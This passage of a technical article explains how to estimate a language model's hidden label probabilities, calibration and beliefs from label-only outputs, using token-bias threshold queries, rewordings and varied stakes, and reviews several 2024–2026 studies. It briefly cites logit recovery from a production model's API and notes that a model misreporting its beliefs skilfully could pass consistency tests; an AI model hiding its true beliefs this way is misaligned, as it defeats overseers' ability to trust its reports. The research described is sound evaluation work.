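| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | abusive | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.10 | abusive | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −1.95 | acceptable | 0.75 to 0.875 |
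| 4 | 0.8125 | −1.47 | acceptable | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 5 | 0.78125 | −1.27 | abusive | 0.781 to 0.8125 |

Each query halves the range, so ten queries narrow it to less than 0.001. Plaud and colleagues credit this use of binary search to *Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024), which recovered hidden logits by repeatedly applying token biases. The version by Plaud and colleagues searches log-odds from −15 to 15, and eight queries narrow this to a range 0.12 wide. That range spans at most 0.03 in probability, and much less near 0 and 1, where users may need to tell 0.999 from 0.9999.

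With more than two labels, the user can take each of the other labels in turn and increase the bias on its logit until it replaces the leading label. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two logits. If the gaps for three other labels are 1, 2 and 4, the four probabilities are proportional to 1, e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻⁴, which gives 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, used a similar search with interfaces that list log-probabilities for only the top few tokens. They raised the bias on an unlisted token until it changed the list, then subtracted that bias from the log-probability of the listed token it had matched. If "No" needs a bias of 6.2 to match a token whose log-probability is −3, the log-probability of "No" is −9.2, which is a probability of about 0.0001. They wanted these values to detect whether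 a text had been in a model's training data, but the same search works for class labels.

### The Brier score from one query per item

Recovering every hidden probability is wasteful if the user only wants to know how good the probabilities are on average. The method that Plaud and colleagues published in September 2026 estimates the Brier score from a single threshold query for each labelled item. The user draws a threshold T at random between 0 and 1, tests whether the hidden probability is at least T, and scores the item as follows:

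- 2(1 − T) if the true label is positive and the hidden probability is below T
- 2T if the true label is negative and the hidden probability is at least T
- 0 in all other cases

Suppose the hidden probability is 0.8 and the comment really is abusive, so the true label is 1. In 80% of draws, T is below 0.8 and the score is 0. In the other 20%, the score is between 0 and 0.4, with an average of 0.2. The expected score is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is exactly the Brier score, (1 − 0.8)². As an integral over the thresholds that give a positive score, this is

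∫ 2(1 − t) dt from 0.8 to 1 = (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

The same equality holds for any hidden probability and for either true label, so the average over many items is an unbiased estimate of the model's Brier score.

In this example, the score for one comment has a standard deviation of 0.095, more than twice its mean, so it is almost useless on its own. Averaging over N items reduces the noise. The random thresholds add J/N to the variance of the average, where J is the average variance they cause per item and never exceeds one third. If every comment had a hidden probability of 0.8 and 80% of the comments were abusive, J would be 0.062, and the ordinary Brier scores would have a variance of 0.058. The forum would then need about twice as many labelled comments for the same precision as if it could see the probabilities.

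Log loss is harder to estimate this way. For a positive item whose hidden probability is below T, the score becomes 1/T, which can be very large when the model is confidently wrong. If the hidden probability is 0.01, the log loss is 4.6, but the estimate for that item has a standard deviation of 8.8. Plaud and colleagues recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 and adjusting the scores to compensate. For one Qwen model, this cut the typical error in log loss from about 1.15 to 0.26. The Brier estimate was off by less than 0.007 in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tested.

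### Calibration error from one query per item

Estimating calibration error requires a different procedure, because it depends on which items fall into each bin of hidden probability. Placing an item in a bin takes two queries, one at each edge. Plaud and colleagues instead divide the items at random into as many groups as there are bins, test each group at a different bin edge, and compare neighbouring groups.

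Suppose the forum has 1,000 labelled comments and five bins. It tests 200 comments at a threshold of 0.6, where 100 pass and 80 of those are abusive. It tests another 200 at 0.8, where 60 pass and 54 of those are abusive. Subtracting the second result from the first suggests that about 40 in every 200 comments have a hidden probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and that 26 of those 40 are abusive. That is 65%, compared with 70% at the middle of the bin. The bin holds a fifth of the comments, so it contributes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the calibration error. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the contributions from all five bins.

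More bins make the midpoints more accurate but leave fewer comments in each group. Random errors also accumulate, because the method adds up absolute values and noise in one bin can't cancel noise in another. For M bins and N items, Plaud and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most a constant times

M³/N + 1/M²

provided that the true frequency of the positive label changes smoothly with the hidden probability. The best M grows in proportion to N^(1/5), and the bound then shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/5). With visible probabilities, the corresponding bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3). Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes about 316 times as many items with one query each, compared with 32 times as many when the probabilities are visible. These are upper bounds, but in simulations with a perfectly calibrated model the actual errors shrank at about the same rates.

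### Tests of the one-query method

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they could compare its estimates with the ECE calculated from the real probabilities. The table gives the typical error of each estimate on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions.

| Model | ECE from real probabilities | Threshold, 1 query | Written confidence, 1 query | Sampling, 1 query | Sampling, 4 queries | Binary search, 4 queries |
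|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

They ran the same comparison on exam questions turned into true/false items. Across both datasets, the threshold method was the most accurate single-query method in six of the eight combinations. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose hidden probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so even crude estimates did well. With four queries per item, binary search beat the threshold method in five of the eight combinations. Binary search is the better choice when labelled items are scarce and calls are cheap.

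The same threshold answers are enough for temperature scaling, because the user can recompute the estimated log loss for any candidate temperature without further queries. A temperature fitted with one query per calibration item achieved over 98% of the improvement from fitting with visible probabilities. Binary search needed five or six queries per item to do as well.

### Conditions for threshold queries

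Threshold queries depend on the token bias moving the margin between two labels by a known amount and having no other effect. Plaud and colleagues assume that each label is a single token, decoding is greedy and the model returns one of the two labels. They used "A" and "B" as labels and added 50 to both logits, which left the gap between them unchanged but prevented the model from choosing any other token. The returned letter agreed with the real probability in all 4,000 trial queries. They then simulated the large experiments from stored logits, so the results don't come from a commercial interface.

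Several common settings break these assumptions:

- If a label has several tokens, a bias on the first one tests only that token's probability.
- If the interface samples at temperature 1, the label is random, and one query no longer gives a definite answer about the threshold.
- If the model reasons in writing before it answers, a large bias on "A" can disrupt the reasoning. Even if it doesn't, the margin depends on the reasoning text and can change from one run to the next.

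An interface that silently ignores the bias is more dangerous, because the results can look normal. The model would return its usual label at every threshold, and the binary search would end near 0 or 1 for every comment. The forum can check for this by adding a very large bias to the less likely label. The model should then return that label.

The probability also depends on which letter stands for which answer. Swapping the meanings of "A" and "B" changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral, 19.7 for Llama, 5.6 for Qwen and 4.0 for Gemma. Plaud and colleagues therefore assigned the letters at random for each question, which balances a preference for one letter over a dataset but not for any single item. A binary search on one comment can recover the probability to any number of decimal places, but only for one assignment of letters, and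 the other assignment might give a very different number.

### Rewording as a shift of unknown size

A user who can't set a token bias can still shift the margin by rewording the question. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) asked models the same multiple-choice question in several wordings, using greedy decoding. They measured confidence as the share of wordings that produced the most common answer. They proved that when there are two possible answers, this share equals the hidden probability if the shifts in the margin follow a particular distribution.

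Suppose a rewording adds a random amount ε to the margin, and ε follows the standard logistic distribution. This is a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the chance that ε falls below any value x is σ(x). The share of rewordings that return "abusive" is then

P(m + ε > 0) = P(ε > −m) = 1 − σ(−m) = σ(m)

A comment with a hidden probability of 0.8 for the label "abusive" would get that label from eight in ten rewordings on average, even though any single wording gives the same label every time.

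The same calculation applies to repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. Sampling one of two tokens at temperature 1 is equivalent to adding standard logistic noise to the margin and taking the label with the higher score. The software fixes the scale of this noise, whereas the scale of the noise from rewording depends on how much the wordings differ and how strongly the model responds to the differences.

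If the noise has scale s instead of 1, the share becomes σ(m/s). So s has the same effect as a temperature, and halving s changes a share of 0.8 to 0.94.

| Noise scale | Share of "abusive" if the hidden probability is 0.8 | Hidden probability that would give a share of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.996 |

A share of 0.94 is therefore compatible with a hidden probability of 0.80, 0.94 or 0.996. The shares identify only the ratio m/s, the margin relative to the noise. If the noise has the same scale for every comment, the shares still rank the comments correctly. But if rewording affects sarcastic comments more than plain threats, the ranking can be wrong too.

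Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is generally unknown. They checked the shape of the noise with 100 rewordings per question for one model on one dataset and found it approximately logistic. To extend the method to other scales, they use a linear approximation, 0.5 + (p − 0.5)/s, which is accurate only when p is near 0.5. For p = 0.8 and s = 0.5, it gives an impossible probability of 1.1, whereas the exact formula gives 0.94.

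Even if the scale is 1, the recovered margin is an average across the rewordings, which may differ from the margin under the forum's usual prompt. Also, a label that never changes gives only a lower bound. If the model returns "abusive" for all ten of ten independent rewordings, the forum can be 95% confident that the true share of "abusive" labels is above 0.74, which at scale 1 means a hidden probability above 0.74.

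### Early experiments with reworded questions

The experiments in *Just rephrase it!* are now mainly of historical interest, since they used Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. The questions came from three sets of multiple-choice science questions. A separate copy of each model wrote ten new versions of every question without seeing the options, by replacing words with synonyms, by rephrasing or paraphrasing the question, or by adding detail. These are the results for Mistral on the hardest version of the ARC science questions:

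| Method | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, confidence always 100% | 74.2% | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| Token probabilities | 74.2% | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| Ten versions with added detail | 60.2% | 0.509 | 0.847 |

The full results are less favourable to rewording than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it works about as well as access to the logits. They compared token probabilities with the best type of rewording in nine combinations of model and dataset. Rewording had the higher AUROC in all nine, but the worse Brier score in seven and the lower accuracy in eight. The AUROC figures were also computed on different answers, because the most common answer over ten wordings often differs from the model's answer to the original question.

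Accuracy probably fell because some rewordings changed the meaning of the question, as Yang and colleagues suggest. One original question asked which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right answer was saliva. A paraphrase by Llama 2 13B asked where "crucial transformations" first occur to break down nutrients. Without the word "chemical", the option "Teeth in the mouth" becomes a reasonable answer. If the model switches to it, the switch is not evidence about the margin on the original question.

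### Label changes and small margins

According to the hidden-margin model, rewording should mostly change the labels of items with small margins. Researchers can check this prediction on models with visible probabilities, and three studies from 2026 support it.

The studies measure label changes, or flips, in different ways. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani et al., 2026) defines an item's flip rate as the share of reworded prompts whose label differs from that of the original prompt. It also records whether any rewording changed the label. This second measure grows with the number of rewordings. If each one independently has a 10% chance of changing the label, five of them will change it at least once for 41% of items.

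Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested a version of MedGemma 4B that answers yes/no questions about chest X-rays. On 861 items with about five rewordings each, at least one rewording changed the answer for 114 items, or 13%. The entropy of the model's yes/no probabilities predicted these items with an AUROC of 0.823, and a second model, LLaVA-RAD, gave 0.83. With two labels, a smaller margin always means higher entropy, so ranking items by either gives the same result. After the fifth of items with the highest entropy were set aside, the answer changed for 5.7% of the rest, and the error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%.

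Even with an AUROC of 0.82, the item whose answer changed had the larger margin in about 18% of pairs of one changed and one unchanged item. Before fine-tuning, rewording changed the base model's answers for 74% of the items, although its accuracy was 78.7%. Fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers to 13%. Either larger margins or smaller shifts could have caused the drop, and we can't tell which from flip rates alone, just as we can't from label shares.

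Edits that damage the spelling but keep the wording show a similar pattern. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French test questions, or added keyboard typos, and tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Even the stronger edits, which altered 5% to 10% of the words, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. For each model, the researchers split the questions it had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by the gap between its top two probabilities. All six models switched to a wrong answer most often in the group with the smallest gaps and much less often in the others. The smallest Gemma model also switched a noticeable number of answers in the group with the next-smallest gaps.

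Kolbeinsson and colleagues report the same tendency for MedGemma 4B on at most 100 items, where the model decided whether a patient's chart supports an instruction. Items whose label never changed had large margins. As the flip rate rose, the margins became smaller and more variable, and the researchers conclude that uncertainty doesn't fully predict sensitivity to the prompt. For hosted models that return only labels, they use the flip rate as a stand-in for uncertainty. These results support using the flip rate to rank items roughly by uncertainty, but not treating a flip rate of 20% as a hidden probability of 0.80.

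### When label changes add information

Even when a user can see the probabilities, rewording might reveal errors that the probabilities don't show. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) examined this question for image classifiers. They made small changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly, and recorded whether the label changed.

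They start from the fact that if an edit changes the label, the original margin between the top two classes can't be larger than the combined movement of the old and new labels' logits. That movement is at most √2 times the overall size of the shift in the logits. Whether the label changes therefore depends on the original logits and the shift. For someone who can already see the original logits, a label change can add information about correctness only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to shift differently.

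Among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the shift barely separated right from wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 0.515. A score that combined label stability with changes in confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.819 for 16 convolutional networks, while the top probability alone reached 0.876. The combined score also needed seven passes through the network instead of one.

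Testing label stability helped more when something had corrupted the confidence itself. On images with added noise, the classifiers were badly overconfident, and a score based on blurring the image detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. The score that combined label stability with changes in confidence was also much better than the top probability at detecting images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier (0.83 against 0.37 for the smallest alterations). An attacker who knew about the stability test could evade it, but such attacks rarely changed the label. The benefit under noise also nearly disappeared when the researchers used other kinds of corruption to learn how to combine the scores.

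The exact figures may not carry over to language models, but the inequality holds for any classifier that picks the highest logit. It also explains why rewording helps some users more than others. If margins largely determine which labels change, a forum that sees only labels can learn about the margin from those changes, while a forum that can read token probabilities gains little from rewording.

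### Rewordings that break the inference

Inferring a margin from rewordings works only if every version asks the same question. A rewording that changes the meaning gives the model a new margin rather than shifting the original one. For example, a model that is certain an X-ray shows an effusion should answer "yes" to "Is an effusion present?" and "no" to "Can you rule out an effusion?" If three of ten rewordings reverse the question and the model answers all ten correctly, the share of "yes" is 70%. At noise scale 1, that implies a margin of 0.85, although the real margin might be 5 or more.

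When Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded such rewrites in a separate analysis, the AUROC rose only from 0.823 to 0.826. Just ten of the 114 items had changed answers solely because of these rewrites, which is surprisingly few given that about a fifth of all the rewrites reversed the question or changed what it asked. The model probably often answered them as if they were the original question. A stable label can therefore also mislead, because the model may have ignored a change in meaning.

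Rewordings can also keep the meaning and still push every margin the same way. "Could anyone find this comment abusive?" invites more positive answers than "Is this comment clearly abusive?" If the average shift is μ, the share of "abusive" becomes

σ((m + μ) / s)

With s = 1 and μ = 1.39, a comment with a hidden probability of 0.5 gets the label "abusive" from 80% of rewordings. A comment with a hidden probability of 0.8 and no average shift would get the same share. More rewordings of the same kind make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the bias.

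The forum could measure μ and s if it had another way to obtain the hidden probability for some comments, such as sampling its usual prompt many times at temperature 1. According to the formula, the log-odds of the share equal m/s + μ/s, so plotting them against the known margins should give a straight line with slope 1/s and intercept μ/s. The forum can then convert the shares of other comments into margins, as long as the rewordings affect those comments in a similar way. If the points are widely scattered around the line, the rewordings affect different comments differently, and the converted probabilities will be unreliable for individual comments.

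## Inferring one belief from many decisions

A user can also shift a model's decision by changing the stakes. Economists and psychologists do this with people, because people's choices between bets depend on how likely they think an event is. If someone accepts a bet on rain at 4 to 1 but declines one at 2 to 1, both choices are consistent with believing that the chance of rain is between 20% and 33.3%.

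The user asks a language model about the same item repeatedly, varying the penalties for errors or the odds of a bet, and looks for the point where its decision switches. The model's "belief" is the probability of the event that would explain these choices, not its probability of making each decision. Unlike a token bias, which changes the output probabilities directly, the stakes affect the decision only if the model understands and applies them.

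### Three prompts with the same threshold

As in the earlier phishing example, the costs of the two kinds of error set the threshold. If p is the probability that a comment is abusive, deleting it is the better choice when p is at least

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The forum could therefore set the same threshold in three ways:

| Instruction | Calculation | Threshold |
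|---|---|---|
| Delete if the probability of abuse is at least 33.3% | none | 33.3% |
| A missed abusive comment costs twice as much as a false alarm | 1 / (1 + 2) | 33.3% |
| Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the comment is abusive and loses 1 if not | 2p − (1 − p) ≥ 0 | 33.3% |

A decision-maker who cares only about the average result should act on all three or on none. Changing the ratio from 2 to 4, 9 or 19 gives a threshold of 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively.

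### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses such matched prompts to test whether one number per case can explain all of a model's answers about that case. It starts from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it holds the belief and is rational.

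They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and decided whether to vote a particular player out. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average outcome.

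Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for a likelihood, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges and one as a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asked for a plain decision, and the other twelve covered every combination of the four thresholds and three types of instruction. Every prompt told the model to reason before answering.

The researchers gave each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt j, they assumed

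log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

with βⱼ above zero, so that a higher belief always makes action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

switching point = σ(−αⱼ / βⱼ)

Suppose the forum fits this equation to its deletion prompt and finds α = 2.77 and β = 2. The switching point is σ(−1.39), or 20%. A larger β with the same switching point makes the decision more abrupt:

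| Belief z | Chance of deletion, β = 2 | Chance of deletion, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% | 99% |

Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models had gradual, noisy curves and that stronger ones came closer to a sharp threshold.

The same equation works in reverse to infer a belief from decisions. Suppose β is 2, the switching points match the instructed thresholds, and the model deletes a comment at thresholds of 5% and 10% but leaves it up at 20% and 33.3%. These are the probabilities of getting exactly those four decisions:

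| Candidate belief | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the four decisions | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The best-fitting belief is about 14%, but 10% and 20% fit almost as well. Smolin and Wilder combined this kind of evidence with an estimate of how common each value of z was among the training cases.

### How well the hidden number predicts other answers

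In the main test, the researchers inferred z using only the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions from it, then did the reverse. They measured how well the predictions ranked the answers with the concordance index, a version of AUROC that also works for outputs with more than two values. For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models did much worse.

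Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions. One number per case was therefore enough for these prompts, although they all concerned the same yes/no question.

A harder test used a type of instruction that the fit had never included. The equation then had only one α and one β for all the prompts, along with the instructed threshold t:

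log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

The researchers could, for example, fit it to stated thresholds and error costs and use it to predict responses to bets. They also predicted decisions in a domain left out of the fit, and combined both tests. For the best models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Weaker models lost far more accuracy because their responses depended more on the wording.

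With a strong model, one prompt per comment may be enough instead of 16. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the numerical probability alone with predictions from all the other answers, counting only concordance above the chance level of 0.5. For the best models, the verbalised probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the probability alone would need a concordance of 0.86 to recover 90%.

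Weaker models also showed framing effects. Their fitted switching points differed between instructions that should have been equivalent, and they often needed a stronger belief before acting when the action was a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose switching points the researchers plotted.

### How reasoning text changes the belief

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief belongs to a model or to one particular conversation. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain and sampled five reasoning texts per case, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each text, which gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

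About half of the variance among answers on the same case came from differences between the reasoning texts. So if a model's answers about one comment had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, answers that followed the same reasoning text would have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

The researchers also sampled 20 reasoning texts per case and gave all 16 prompts after each one. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same text than when they followed different texts, sometimes by a wide margin, though answers from different texts still had some predictive value. A forum that asks for a probability in one call and a decision in another should therefore expect some mismatch, even from a coherent model.

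### Bets, searches and challenges that contradict stated confidence

Other studies have found large gaps between what models write and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first offered each model a bet on a fair coin when the market put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. If p is the model's belief and m is a lower market price, a bettor maximising average money should stake everything. One maximising the average logarithm of wealth should stake this share of it:

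(p − m) / (1 − m)

For the coin at a price of 25%, that is a third of the capital. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, so most could do the task when the question gave them the probability.

The main experiment used forecasting questions from Metaculus, a prediction platform. The researchers asked for the model's confidence, then showed it the market probability in a separate prompt and asked for a bet. No model bet on the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. However, each model's bets were consistent with each other, with a correlation of around 90% between its choices of side under the two betting goals.

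In a second experiment, models could use a search tool when they were unsure of a trivia answer. Most models searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in.

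Pal and colleagues also compared the three kinds of estimate. Consistency here runs from −1 to 1:

| Estimate | Average ECE (lower is better) | Average consistency with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Verbalised | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Sampled | 0.117 | 0.614 |

The averages are weak evidence for a ranking because they cover different experiments. In the third experiment, the researchers used sampled estimates only for open-weight models. But the averages show that a better-calibrated number need not be a better guide to behaviour. Across models, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17.

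### Information that the stated probability leaves out

A stated probability can move in the right direction and still be incomplete. Suppose the forum's model gives each of 100 comments a 30% probability of being abusive, then deletes 40 of them in separate calls. If half of the deleted comments are abusive but only a sixth of the others are, the decisions contain information about abuse that the stated probabilities do not.

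Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, built a test on this idea. They gave 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, five times each, to GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The model wrote the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

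Researchers can run the test without knowing how the model values each outcome. If the stated probability contains everything the model used about the patient's condition, the model's action should add no information about the true diagnosis. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, though often by a small margin. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three settings, and for two of those three the confidence interval included zero.

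Actions should also move steadily towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly passed this second test, six were borderline, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. Passing both tests would show only that a roughly rational agent with the stated belief could have behaved the same way. It would not prove that the model holds that belief, because a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass.

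### Small models whose beliefs move with the stakes

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with at most 12 billion parameters. For each of 200 cases from 20 datasets, they averaged five probabilities that the model wrote before seeing any stakes. They then presented each case with five pairs of error costs in eight framings, such as insurance, trading and a choice between a sure payment and a risky one. The model had to write a probability and an action in the same reply.

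When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability given with them. The probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 more than sampling noise would explain, although the evidence had not changed. Asking for written reasoning cut the contradictions to 5–8% of actions for three of the models.

Fine-tuning helped with both problems. Each training example paired the model's original probability with the action that followed from it, so the training encouraged consistency without correcting the probability. After training on short answers, the excess movement fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Contradictions also fell, but they still made up 16% to 43% of actions when training had excluded all similar framings.

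The researchers also replaced one or both error costs in some prompts with irrelevant text of the same length. Without both costs, the threshold is unknown, so no action is justified. Without training or written reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11% to 43% of items. A forum that infers beliefs from stakes therefore has to check that its model detects them.

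### Beliefs that change with new evidence

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of consistency, whether a model changes its probability by the right amount when it gets new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. If the forum's model gives a comment a 20% chance of being abusive and estimates that a reader's report is three times as likely for an abusive comment as for any other, a report should raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

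Chen and colleagues measured how far models deviate from Bayesian updates, which they call the information processing gap. When evidence was presented in some ways, the models updated in a nearly Bayesian way. With others, they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on the final task. This can happen when the model's assumptions are wrong. If a report is actually six times as likely for an abusive comment, the correct answer is 60%, and a model that answers 55% is less consistent with its own assumptions but more accurate.

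Related answers can also conflict without any new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that they add up to one, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured incoherence as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts. For GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 14 related questions about a stock, the average profit was 0.2% of the money staked, which is small but too large to come from rounding.

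### How far the findings conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from how strictly each study ties a decision to a stated probability. Suppose a model writes 30% for a comment and declines a 4-to-1 bet on it, because it accepts such bets only above 38%. Pal and colleagues would count the refusal as inconsistent, since the bet is profitable above 20%. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder would fit a switching point of 38% and so predict the refusal correctly. Their test on unseen instructions doesn't allow a separate switching point for each framing, so its strong results are better evidence that the best models follow the stated stakes.

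The studies also used different models and prompts. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested are much newer than those in the betting experiment, and the weaker models they tested were incoherent too. Smolin and Wilder also asked for reasoning before every answer. Yamin and colleagues later found that this sharply reduced contradictions in some of the small models they tested. General capability does not fully explain the results, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

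Another difficulty is that the market price in the betting experiment is also evidence about the event. A model that writes 70% on its own might see a market price of 80%, conclude that other forecasters have independent reasons to expect the event, and raise its estimate to 85%. Betting on the event would then be rational, although the original 70% implies a bet against it. It is unclear how many of the mismatches this explains.

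The two sets of results on whether a stated probability is complete are consistent. Yamin and colleagues found that one stated number misses some of the information behind a decision, and Smolin and Wilder found that it captures most of the information in 15 other answers. Wilder is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. In a different kind of task, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found that reasoning models' stated beliefs correlated well with the options they selected.

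A model can hold the same belief across 16 prompts about one patient and still violate Bayesian consistency by changing that belief by the wrong amount after a blood test. In the medical experiment, models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on tests of whether their probabilities agreed with each other.

The findings on small models are a problem for the method, which assumes that a model's belief stays fixed while the stakes change. Suppose a model's belief is 15%, but rises to 25% when the prompt includes a warning that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The model acts because 25% is above the threshold of 20%, and an observer wrongly concludes that its belief was at least 20% all along.

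### The scale of the hidden number and risk aversion

Decisions alone can't determine the scale of z in Smolin and Wilder's main equation. Write L for the log-odds of z, and define a new scale L′ = c + dL, with d above zero. Then

α + βL = (α − βc/d) + (β/d)L′

so a different α and β give exactly the same predictions for every decision. The researchers fix the scale by assuming that the numerical probability the model writes equals z on average. The verbalised estimate is thus built into the hidden number, which therefore can't serve as an independent check on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

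For example, suppose a model acts as if a comment had a 40% chance of being abusive but writes 60%, and its stated probabilities for other comments are shifted by the same amount in log-odds. The fit would estimate z at 60% and, for an instructed threshold of 33.3%, the switching point at 53%. The forum could not tell from these estimates whether the model overstates its belief or applies too strict a threshold. As with rewordings of unknown strength, the order of the comments is easier to recover than the exact probabilities.

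Risk aversion can also look like a lower belief. If a model treats losing a point as λ times as bad as gaining one is good, a bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking only when p is at least

λ / (λ + r)

With λ = 1.5 and r = 2, the threshold is 43% instead of 33.3%. A model with a belief of 40% would decline the bet, and an observer who assumed it was risk-neutral would infer a belief below 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion could explain the higher thresholds for bets. Comparing bets to stated thresholds helps, because a stated threshold involves no gamble.

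*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to take on contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported, but only after the researchers had fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The size of a bet is also ambiguous because it can reflect a model's utility function as well as its beliefs. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), Qwen 3 Max Thinking generally bet more where it had a larger advantage, but in one round it staked the minimum on every question.

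Some restriction on preferences is necessary because, as Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs*, sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. The equations for z restrict preferences by requiring every decision to become more likely as the belief rises.

Even excellent predictions would not show that the model computes with a single number. All 16 prompts contained the same patient profile, so a model that reassessed it in much the same way each time would also give answers that one number could summarise. The reasoning experiment doesn't settle this, because the later prompts included the shared reasoning text, which the model could reread. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. For the forum, a number that predicts decisions is useful whether or not the model has beliefs.

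### Varying the case instead of the stakes

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) infers a model's decision rule by changing the facts of the case. The method first has the model list yes/no factors that matter for a decision, such as whether a loan applicant has a good credit history. It then presents combinations of these factors and asks the model how likely the outcome is, on a seven-level scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It tests every combination if there are eight factors or fewer (at most 256 combinations), and a random 256 if there are more.

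The next step fits a logistic model, with a weight for each factor and for each pair of factors. Suppose the forum uses two factors, f₁ for a threat and f₂ for a joke between friends, and gets

P(abusive) = σ(−2 + 4f₁ − f₂ − 1.5f₁f₂)

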